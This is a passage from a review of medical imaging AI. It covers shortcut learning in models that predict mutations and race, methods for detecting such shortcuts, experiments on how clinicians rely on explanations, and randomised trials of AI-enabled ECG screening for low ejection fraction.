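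The group used a laser to cut small clusters of cells out of lung tumours and tested each cluster for KRAS mutations, so they knew the mutation status of individual clusters rather than only of the whole slide. They trained a network on these clusters and then used it to classify each cluster on a slide. Its classifications were no better than guesses and were often wrong. Yet a network given ordinary slides identified the mutation correctly most of the time. According to the institute, that network was responding to signs of inflammation, which is only weakly associated with KRAS mutations.

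The institute is describing its own researchers' work and gives no accuracy figures. The experiment is good evidence that the network had not learned to recognise the mutation in individual cells. It is weaker evidence that slides contain no sign of the mutation, because a network may need more clusters to learn a faint sign, and isolating cells with a laser destroys any sign in how the tissue is arranged.

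Work on other cancers suggests that the answer depends on the mutation. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* tested networks on colorectal slides from patients in a separate study. Predictions of BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair, were accurate enough for clinical use, but predictions of KRAS mutations were not. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, cites one study with an AUC near 0.60 for KRAS and another in which accuracy dropped at a hospital in Seoul. For pancreatic cancer, *Deep Learning on H&E Pathology Images Predicts KRAS and TP53 Mutations* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.70 at a new hospital. Those AUCs are for the best of several versions tried there, so they are probably a little too high.

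A model may predict a mutation accurately by detecting something other than the mutation. *Assessing Genotype-Phenotype Correlations with Deep Learning in Colorectal Cancer* (2025) examined the image patches that most influenced a network's predictions in 25 cases, and found that the network used patterns typical of microsatellite instability to predict several different genetic changes. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports a University of Warwick study that found that other molecular and clinical factors often confounded biomarker predictions.

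These patterns are real features of the tumour, unlike a letter on an X-ray, and the network may detect them at any hospital. But it will tend to be wrong about patients who have either the patterns or the mutation but not both. Developers can check for these errors by measuring accuracy separately in tumours with and without the instability.

UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* describes a study in which networks easily identified which institution had submitted a slide. If one hospital treats more patients with a certain mutation, a network can recognise the hospital and use that to help predict the mutation.

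### Race in X-rays

Networks can detect a patient's race in medical images from many hospitals, and nobody has fully explained how. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUCs were between 0.94 and 0.99 on three large American collections of chest X-rays, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when the team trained a network on one collection and tested it on another. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients on mammograms, CT scans, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

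The team then tested possible explanations. A model that used age, sex, disease and body build, but no image, had an AUC of only 0.65. The networks did almost as well on patients with no recorded disease as on everyone else. However, a network trained on data with equal rates of disease in each group had an AUC of 0.75. Disease may contribute to the networks' performance, or the balanced dataset may have been too small for the network to learn well.

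Networks still predicted race well when trained on low-pass filtered images, which keep blurred shapes but lose fine detail, or on high-pass filtered images, which keep fine texture but lose the broad shapes. Accuracy fell substantially only when the blurring was severe. Some of the high-pass images were so degraded that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

Gichoya and colleagues could not locate the signal their models used to predict race either. When they covered the areas that heat maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, the models could predict race from one ninth of the image almost as well as from the whole image.

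Accuracy barely fell in this last result, so different parts of an X-ray must mostly repeat the same information. If they were independent, like the 10,000 faint pixels in the invented picture, a ninth of the image would contain only a third of the gap between the groups, and a model with an AUC of 0.97 would drop to about 0.73. The repeated information could come from a property of the whole recording, such as the exposure or how the machine processes contrast, or from a property of the whole body, such as how its tissues absorb X-rays.

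In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced 298,827 X-rays to the number of pixels at each brightness level. This discards all the anatomy, but they could still detect race.

According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), William Lotter's 2024 study showed that technical factors in how staff take X-rays, such as the view, contribute a great deal to networks' ability to detect race. Staff usually X-ray standing patients from back to front, and patients too ill to stand from front to back. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026), an analysis of 112,104 X-rays, front-to-back images were more likely to have common abnormalities on record, even after adjustment for age and sex. Lotter reported that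 correcting for technical factors reduced the difference between racial groups in how often models missed disease.

The view can't be the whole explanation. By the formula above, a yes-or-no feature produces an AUC of 0.97 only if it is 94 percentage points more common in one group than in the other, and a hospital is unlikely to X-ray two racial groups that differently. Other settings could add to the signal, and they may vary with race in similar ways across American hospitals, which would explain why the networks work in several of them. But Gichoya and colleagues found that networks trained on X-rays from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site still predicted race well.

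*RadDiff* (2026) goes further than Lotter and concludes that non-biological factors account for most of networks' ability to predict race. The researchers trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, selected images of White and Asian patients that it classified with more than 95% confidence, and used software to describe the differences in words. This method can identify possible cues, but it can't show how much of the accuracy they account for, and it would miss any cue that has no name. The strongest support for the conclusion comes from heart ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. The researchers attribute the networks' limited success at predicting race to known differences between the groups. But ultrasound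 and X-rays record different properties of tissue, so this result doesn't establish what networks detect in X-rays.

No one has yet shown how much of the 0.97 would remain if patients of different races had the same body composition and X-ray settings.

### Whether diagnostic models use race

A network that can predict race doesn't necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze them, and trained a small add-on to predict race from their internal numbers. The add-on reached an AUC of only 0.64, far below that of networks trained to predict race directly. They also describe work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much information about race in disease-detecting networks as in a network trained on everyday photographs, so learning to detect disease had apparently added little.

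Subgroup results give more reason for concern. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) found that models more often wrongly classified Black patients as healthy. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Glocker's team found that such differences tend to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases. But MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the models that predict demographics best also differ most in diagnostic accuracy between groups. That would make sense if they use demographics as a shortcut, but the models probably differ in other ways that could also explain the result.

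Sutariya and Petersen also tried to remove the information by cropping each image to a box around the lungs or by blanking out everything outside the lungs and a margin around them.

| Images | Race AUC, same hospital | Race AUC, elsewhere | Disease AUC, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Blanked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

*Figures from Sutariya and Petersen.*

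They recommend cropping, which reduced the race signal in the outside data and barely worsened diagnosis. But the average difference in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups fell only slightly in the outside data, from 0.078 to 0.068, and rose slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035, at the hospital that supplied the training data.

### Checks that need no explanation

Testing a model at other hospitals can reveal that it relies on a shortcut, as it did for the COVID-19 networks. This works only if the shortcut is absent or different at the new hospital, so developers should choose hospitals with different equipment, patients and practices for deciding who gets an X-ray in bed.

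Developers can also compare patients with and without the disease whose images came from the same scanner, clinic, view and year. In the bean example, a network that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.5 among patients at any one clinic. This matching accounts only for recorded factors, and it can remove real information. If very ill patients have their X-rays in bed, comparing only bedside patients leaves out most of the mildly ill ones, and the model may look worse than it is.

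Results by subgroup can reveal that a model performs poorly for some patients, but they are less useful for finding the cause, since a difference between groups may come from a shortcut, poor labels or a different mix of diseases.

The knee study suggests testing whether the same method can predict something it shouldn't be able to. Obermeyer's team did a version of this when it compared deaths from faulty heart rhythms with other cardiac arrests. The best outcome to test is one that varies with the clinic and equipment in the same way as the disease, but has no plausible effect on the image. If the method predicts that outcome well, the data contain shortcuts that could also inflate the accuracy for the disease, though a poor prediction doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

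Researchers can also hide the part of the image that should matter. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), networks trained on whole chest X-rays did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs. When nobody knows where the signal is, researchers can't choose which organ to hide, but they can still hide the whole body. If the model can predict disease from only the borders and printed letters, it has learned a shortcut.

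### Checks that need an explanation

Heat maps revealed that models were using the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays, but they could not show how models identified race, because no region stood out. They can also mislead when the shortcut and the disease are in the same place. *Mask of Truth* found that, in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, a network could be using the right region but the wrong feature within it.

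Altered images can show what changes within a region. For example, generated photographs revealed that a network was using eyeliner to make its predictions. Developers can also make planned changes to images. *RoentMod* (2026) presents software that modifies chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts in models.

| Case | What exposed the problem | What would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|
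| COVID-19 | Tests on another dataset, then heat maps and swapped letters | Tests on new patients from the same dataset |
| Beans and beer | Choosing outcomes a knee X-ray can't show | Tests at the same clinics, or a heat map by itself |
| KRAS in lung cancer | Testing individual clusters of cells | Tests on more ordinary slides with the same link to inflammation |
| Race | Training networks to predict race directly | Tests at other hospitals, or heat maps |

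DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should not use a model until developers have examined it with explanation methods. Their study partly supports this, since swapping the letters revealed a cause that the drop in accuracy alone had not. But they had already found the drop without explanation methods, and the letters were easy to recognise.

### Telling a shortcut from a discovery

DeGrave and colleagues were suspicious when heat maps highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, partly because radiologists don't routinely look there for COVID-19. That is reasonable for a disease whose signs on an X-ray are well known, but the same reasoning would reject every discovery of a signal humans can't perceive. For example, pathologists didn't routinely look for tumour cells next to fat, so a heat map marking that fat might have seemed like a mistake.

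A better test is to record the same patients in different ways. If researchers X-ray the same people on two machines and the scores depend on the machine, the model is using a shortcut, however accurate it was before. If each person's score stays the same, the signal probably comes from the body. For models that predict race, this test could separate the effect of X-ray settings from that of tissue.

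A model may respond to a bodily signal other than the disease, such as sex, age or inflammation, which stays with the patient from one scanner to another. It may also rely on signs of treatment. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites models that used chest drains to detect a collapsed lung. Because drains treat a collapsed lung, such a model works best on patients who have already been diagnosed and may miss the untreated patients who need it most. To rule out these signals, researchers have to compare patients who are alike in age, sex and treatment but differ in the disease, or examine the tissue directly, as Serre's group did with its laser.

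## Experiments and surveys on how clinicians and patients respond to explanations

Researchers who suspect that a model relies on a shortcut can spend months comparing scanners or testing clusters of cells, but a clinician has only a few minutes to judge the model's output for one patient. Lim and colleagues, among others, hope that an explanation will help clinicians notice in that time when the model is wrong. Several teams have tested this by showing clinicians a model's output with and without an explanation.

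### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three outcomes that these studies measure and people often confuse: trust, reliance and appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the model changes a clinician's decisions. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is more accurate than the clinician and not otherwise. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong and the clinician's own judgement would have been right, and under-reliance is ignoring the model when it is right and the clinician is wrong.

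When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a sonographer judges from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is 200 days along, the model estimates 220, and she settles on 213. She has moved 13 of the 20 days towards the model, so the weight she gave its estimate is $13/20 = 0.65$. If the true figure is 216 days, the model was closer than her first estimate, and she was right to move towards it. If the true figure is 202, her first estimate was closer, and the same weight is over-reliance.

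Many studies of explanations measure only whether people trust the system. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a 2024 review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with more trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. One of the seven was a survey that asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) likewise counts ten studies that link trust to a system's ability to explain its output, but neither review's findings show whether the systems deserved that trust.

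A study that measures decisions can still fail to detect uncritical reliance on AI. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) gave participants only correct advice, so anyone who followed every recommendation without thinking would have gotten a perfect score.

### How more agreement can mean more mistakes

An invented example shows why the difference matters. A doctor makes a yes-or-no diagnosis in each of 100 cases, helped by a model that is right in 80 of them. She sees only the model's outputs in these cases, then sees both outputs and explanations in 100 similar cases.

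| | Output only | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | 70 | 72 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 14 |
| Total agreement | 78 | 86 |
| Correct diagnoses | 82 | 78 |

She gets a case right by following a right output or rejecting a wrong one, so she scores $70 + 12 = 82$ without explanations and $72 + 6 = 78$ with them. The explanations led her to accept two more right outputs and six more wrong ones, and her score fell from above the model's own score to below it. A study that measured only agreement would count the explanations as a success, because she accepted eight more outputs.

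This can happen if explanations make every output sound more reasonable. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) suggests that an explanation presents the evidence and the model's reasoning in an easily understood form, which may lead people to look for evidence that fits the model's answer and overlook evidence against it. The effect should be strongest when they are short of time.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, describes an experiment that varied whether the AI's advice was correct. In that experiment, explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

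### Experiments in which the model was sometimes wrong

In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan built faulty models to test whether explanations would expose them. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each participant was assigned three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a biased one. The team randomly chose about half of the participants to see heat maps as well.

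Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The team estimated that heat maps improved accuracy on biased predictions by 2.3 points, but the uncertainty range was −2.7 to 7.2, so the true benefit could easily be zero.

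Taken at face value, these numbers imply a limit on how many biased predictions a hospital could tolerate. Without heat maps, the gains and losses cancel out when the share of biased predictions is

$$\frac{2.9}{2.9 + 11.3} \approx 20\%$$

and with heat maps the limit is about 33%. That would be a worthwhile improvement if it were real, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

The conditions also favoured explanations. Any clinician can tell bone from lung, so one who understood the heat map had a good reason to distrust the prediction. A heat map of a signal she couldn't perceive wouldn't give her that reason. Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

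A team at Johns Hopkins University and other centres compared two types of explanation in 2022. It showed eight chest X-rays to 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice from a simulated AI system, which was correct for six and incorrect for two. Some doctors saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own.

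When the advice was correct, doctors who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a typical X-ray. When it was incorrect, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that may be due to chance. Boxes helped most with a rib fracture, which was diagnosed by 64% of doctors who saw boxes and 46% of those who saw a typical X-ray. This makes sense because a fracture is easy to overlook but easy to confirm once someone points it out. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either type is better than none.

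Doctors also accepted advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether or not the advice was correct, but their ratings of its usefulness were not detectably higher. Asking only for their opinions of the explanations would have missed this effect on their behavior.

The explanations in the next experiment were closer to a dermatologist's own. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a model that looks for named features, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation lists the features it found and outlines them on the image. The team asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in three rounds, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation too.

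The explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the model by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 72.3% to 73.2%, which could be due to chance. Their agreement with the model rose slightly, from 77.1% to 79.5% of all cases, and from 63.0% to 67.9% of cases where the model was wrong. The latter increase could also be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as in the invented example.

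Two further results suggest that clinicians' trust didn't follow the model's reliability very closely. In the final round, clinicians also saw whether the model was confident, and their average trust score was 6.95 when it was and 6.96 when it wasn't. Trust depended much more on whether the clinician and the model agreed, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't. When clinicians can't perceive the signal, they can't use agreement with their own judgment even as a rough guide.

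The table adds an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons from a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

| Experiment | Accuracy alone | With output | With output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased models | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
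| Melanoma | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

*The respiratory failure figures with a model are calculated from the reported changes.*

With working models, the output alone added 2.9 to 6.1 points, and the explanation added another 0.8 to 1.5. Explanations can add more, as the 4.7-point gain in Senoner and colleagues' lung experiment shows, but most of the benefit in the table comes from knowing the model's answer.

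Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models, and judged only eight to be at low risk of bias. In several studies, explanations based on named concepts or similar examples were associated with better decisions. Heat maps more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Most imperceptible signals have no named concepts, but developers could still show clinicians similar past cases.

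### When the clinician can't check the explanation

In nearly all these experiments, participants could look at the lung or the mole and decide whether the explanation made sense. The experiment by Nicolson and colleagues comes closest to an exception. Sonographers normally work out how far along a pregnancy is by measuring the fetus, but here nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar had to estimate it from the look of an ultrasound image, which nobody had trained them to do. Working alone, they were wrong by an average of 23.5 days, compared with 9.4 for the model. They could see some of the signal, since they could name two or three features that they had used in a typical image, but they interpreted it poorly.

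The model's explanations included heat maps and showed which parts of the image resembled parts of its training images. The idea was to imitate a clinician who says a fetus looks like a 30-week one she has seen before. Each participant judged 65 images in three rounds.

| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
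| Average weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

*Figures from Nicolson and colleagues.*

None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant. If the participants had simply copied the model, their average error would have been 9.4 days, so the explanations closed only 1.4 days of the remaining 6.3-day gap. The participants' main mistake in the final round was under-reliance, or keeping to their own judgment when the model was better, which was about twice as common as over-reliance.

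Participants' responses varied widely around the averages. One participant went from agreeing with the model 49% of the time to 98% after seeing explanations, and another went from 97% to 69%. Some said the explanations helped, while others found them confusing or noticed that the model didn't assess images the way a clinician would. Those who found them helpful tended to improve more, but nothing the team knew about participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

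The experiment had only ten participants, so it could have missed a useful effect. The team also compared rounds with a statistical test meant for separate groups of people, which makes it harder to detect changes in the same people. But explanations always came last, as they did in the melanoma experiment, so practice may account for some of the small improvement.

*Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a 2026 review of other work on hard-to-see signals, reports that no study tested whether explanations changed anyone's accuracy or decisions. The models it covers detect a tear in the body's main artery, some from an ordinary electrocardiogram alone, and most came with some form of explanation. One explanation showed that a model treated ST elevation, a well-known sign of a heart attack, as evidence against a tear. That is useful to developers, because the model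 may partly have learned to recognise patients with other conditions.

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues ran a randomised study of predictions of death, using written cases. Clinicians can't check such predictions at the time, just as they can't check a signal they can't see, but the study tested the predictions rather than explanations of such a signal.

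None of these experiments explained a signal that clinicians could not see at all and then counted which outputs they followed. The invented doctor gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose that she can't see the signal and has no other evidence, so she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones and follows the same share $s$ of both. The number of cases she gets right is

$$80s + 20(1 - s) = 20 + 60s$$

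If she follows 78% of outputs, she gets about 67 cases right. If an explanation persuades her to follow 86%, she gets about 72 right. The same rise in agreement lost her four cases in the earlier example, but here it gains her about five, even if the explanation is nonsense. She does best by following every output, which gives her the model's own score of 80.

Now suppose the model relied on a shortcut and is right in only 40 of 100 cases at her hospital. Her score is $40s + 60(1 - s)$, or $60 - 20s$, so the same explanation lowers it from about 44 to 43. When she can't judge the outputs, a persuasive explanation brings her closer to the model's accuracy, whether that is higher or lower than her own. It can't help her do better than the model or reveal that the model has stopped working.

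Over-reliance also needs a different remedy when clinicians can't perceive the pattern a model detects. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* notes that people over-rely on AI less often if they have to form a judgement before seeing its advice. That can help a clinician who has symptoms or blood tests to go on, but it won't help if her first judgement is a guess about a photograph.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test in which the team secretly replaced the real explanations for recommended insulin doses with shuffled ones in ten cases, after experts had checked that none of the shuffled ones made sense by accident. Researchers could adapt this design to test heat maps for a model that predicts sex from retinal photographs. If ophthalmologists followed the model just as readily when shown another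 patient's heat map, the real maps would be persuading them without giving them useful information.

### What clinicians and patients say they want

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 studies based on interviews, focus groups or observation, with 689 interviewees and 402 focus group participants. Clinicians described different needs. At an American hospital that already used AI to detect sepsis, 20 doctors and nurses were generally willing to trust it without fully understanding it, though some worried that relying on it would erode their skills. In Sweden, clinicians, managers and developers linked trust to transparency, but also to reliability and quality checks.

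Patients often talked about the results they wanted from AI. Seventeen patient and family advisers in Canada wanted it to shorten waiting times, speed up diagnosis, improve accuracy and communication, and empower patients. Fifty Australian women broadly accepted AI in breast screening, as long as people stayed involved and the AI performed well. Twenty patients at a Dutch hospital raised concerns that included accountability and proof that the technology works. Explanations of individual results do not appear by name in any of these lists, although "communication" could include them. Kuo and colleagues point out that patients are under-represented in this research.

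Clinicians seem to like explanations that resemble their own reasoning. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) studied software that estimates how far a cancer has spread. The explanation that matched clinical reasoning produced the most trust, while an abstract display often undermined it. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* quotes a doctor who was comfortable with a psychiatric tool because its recommendations "never surprised" its users. A model that detects something new in a scan will surprise its users, so it cannot earn their trust in this way.

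Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists about diagnosing melanoma. They conclude that AI splits a diagnosis into two steps that a doctor working alone would mix together. The model makes a prediction, and the doctor then judges what to do about it. This division fits models that detect imperceptible signals quite well, since the doctor couldn't have made the prediction herself. The study is exploratory, and 11 of the 17 dermatologists worked at a clinic where the interviewer was operational director. She knew the setting well, but her colleagues may have been careful about what they told her.

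Interviews like these can help predict whether clinicians will accept a tool, what they will complain about and what patients will want to know, but they are less useful for predicting how people will behave once they are using it. Many of the studies that Kuo and colleagues collected asked about hypothetical systems, and opinions can change with use. In the ultrasound experiment, participants' average agreement that they would be comfortable using such software in their practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 before they used it to 3.5 afterward. Clinicians with the same tool can also use it differently. Among 14 radiologists at a German hospital who had software for diagnosing strokes, some examined its results whether or not they agreed with them, some used it mainly for reassurance when it agreed with them, and others saw no benefit.

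Patients also have little reason to say no when asked whether they would like an explanation, because it seems to have no downside. Researchers would learn more by asking them to choose between a model that finds 90 of 100 cancers and gives no reasons, and one that finds 85 and explains each result. By varying the numbers, researchers could work out how many missed cancers people would accept in return for explanations.

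Even then, the answers would need careful interpretation. Some patients might choose the second model because they assume that a doctor who sees the reasons will catch its mistakes. Experiments can test this assumption, and so far they give it little support. Other patients might want the reasons regardless of their effect on accuracy.

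## Trials that test results in patients

When nobody can check a model's output by looking at the recording, the case for using it has to rest on what happens to patients. Justifying a model this way, whether or not anyone understands its reasoning, is called outcome validation, and London's argument for opaque models depends on it. The evidence comes in steps, each ruling out a problem that the previous step could have missed.

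| Step | What researchers do | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accuracy | Run the model on stored recordings from patients it didn't train on | The model only memorised its training patients |
| External validation | Run the same fixed model on recordings from other hospitals | It works only with one hospital's machines and patients |
| Prospective accuracy | Run it on new patients as they arrive, and give all of them the confirming test | It looked accurate only because of which old records were complete |
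| Randomised effect on diagnosis | Release the outputs for a random half of doctors or patients, and count diagnoses | Doctors ignore the outputs, or would have found the disease anyway |
| Randomised effect on health | Do the same, but count deaths, strokes or hospital stays | Acting on the outputs does patients no good |

Researchers have taken models that read ECGs through every step, though no single model has passed them all.

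### Accuracy on recordings

Much of this work concerns the ejection fraction, the ultrasound measure that Obermeyer's team compared its model with. According to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a September 2026 review, the ECG contains information about the heart's structure that a human reader can't extract.

Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a network at the Mayo Clinic on ECGs from 44,959 patients to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less, as measured by ultrasound. On another 52,870 patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. Some of its false alarms may have been early warnings, because among patients whose hearts were still pumping adequately, those it flagged later developed a low ejection fraction at about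 four times the rate of the others. But the network may also have flagged older or sicker people, who were likely to develop heart trouble anyway.

*Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (2026) used ECGs from 16,000 patients at four American institutions. The software's quality checks rejected 2,040 of the recordings. Any accuracy figure therefore applies only to the 87% that the software accepted, and a hospital with older machines might have more recordings rejected. Anumana, the company behind the software, paid for the study, but only Mayo had access to the data.

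The prospective studies used simpler devices. Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022), in *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, tested a stethoscope that also records an ECG on 1,050 patients in London who had ultrasound results. *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* gives a full count for 1,007 patients. The model flagged 339, of whom 84 (about a quarter) had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, and it missed 15 others at or below that cut-off. Of the patients it didn't flag, 97.8% were above the cut-off, but so were 90.2% of all the patients.

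### Whether doctors find more disease

An accurate model can help patients only if doctors act on its results. The EAGLE trial, published as *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), tested whether Mayo's model changed what doctors diagnosed. Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to receive the model's results or to provide usual care. The teams cared for 22,641 adults who had an ECG and no known heart failure. The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days.

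In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with their own model on 13,631 inpatients at a hospital in Taiwan, none of whom were under a cardiologist's care. They randomised patients rather than doctors and counted diagnoses within 30 days.

| | EAGLE, usual care | EAGLE, with model | Taiwan, usual care | Taiwan, with model |
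|---|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 14.5% | 19.5% | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| Ultrasound, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| Ultrasound, flagged patients | 38.1% | 49.6% | 42.5% | 36.7% |

*The Taiwanese ultrasound figures for flagged patients are calculated from the trial's counts.*

Both trials found four or five extra cases per 1,000 patients, but apparently in different ways. The American doctors scanned more of the flagged patients, while the Taiwanese doctors scanned fewer but were better at choosing which ones to scan, perhaps because they more often asked a cardiologist first (29.3% of flagged patients against 23.5%). Tsai and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they thought of it only after seeing the results.

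In EAGLE, the model flagged only 6% of patients, so the five-point rise among them accounts for about three of the five extra cases per 1,000. The other two or so came from patients the model had not flagged, and may be due to chance or to differences between the teams in each arm.

The Taiwanese result also calls for some caution because the team changed the trial's main outcome. The registration originally specified an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days, and a target of 84,000 patients. The team updated it in October 2024, 17 months after the last patients entered the study. The team discloses this and gives reasons, but readers can't rule out that the original outcome would have looked worse.

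A third trial, in Nigeria, tested an AI stethoscope on about 1,200 pregnant women and new mothers. According to *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, doctors found twice as many cases of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease with the stethoscope. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, pools the three trials and estimates that access to a model raises new diagnoses by 36%, with a margin of error from 12% to 64%.

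### What the doctors were told

The EAGLE doctors got very little explanation. *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes a report with two versions, one that required no action and one that suggested ordering an ultrasound. A positive result also triggered an email. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) adds that the report briefly described the algorithm and gave a phone number for more information. Neither paper suggests that doctors learned what in a patient's trace had led to the flag. In Taiwan, doctors saw an on-screen alert that the patient was at high risk.

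Diagnoses rose even though doctors had no explanation of the signal, so they can make some use of a signal they can't see without one, at least when they can check it with a scan. An explanation might have led them to use it more, since half of the flagged patients in EAGLE never had the scan.

Barry and colleagues interviewed 29 clinicians from the teams that had followed the alerts most and least often. A few doubted the model's output for a particular patient, and some said that results were hard to discuss with patients without an explanation. One disliked the idea of phoning someone to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so". But most of their complaints were practical: alerts arrived for people with known heart disease or for tests that another department had ordered, and nobody had time for the extra call. Clinicians rarely opened the report after reading the email, so few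 would have seen an explanation in the report. The main themes were similar in both sets of teams, which gives no sign that doctors who acted on the alerts and those who didn't differed in how much they wanted explanations.

### How many patients a trial needs

Low ejection fraction is uncommon in primary care, so trials have to be large. If researchers randomise individuals, the number needed in each group is roughly

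$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the expected rates of diagnosis in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 1.6% to 2.1%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.01574 + 0.02056)}{0.005^2} \approx 11{,}400$$

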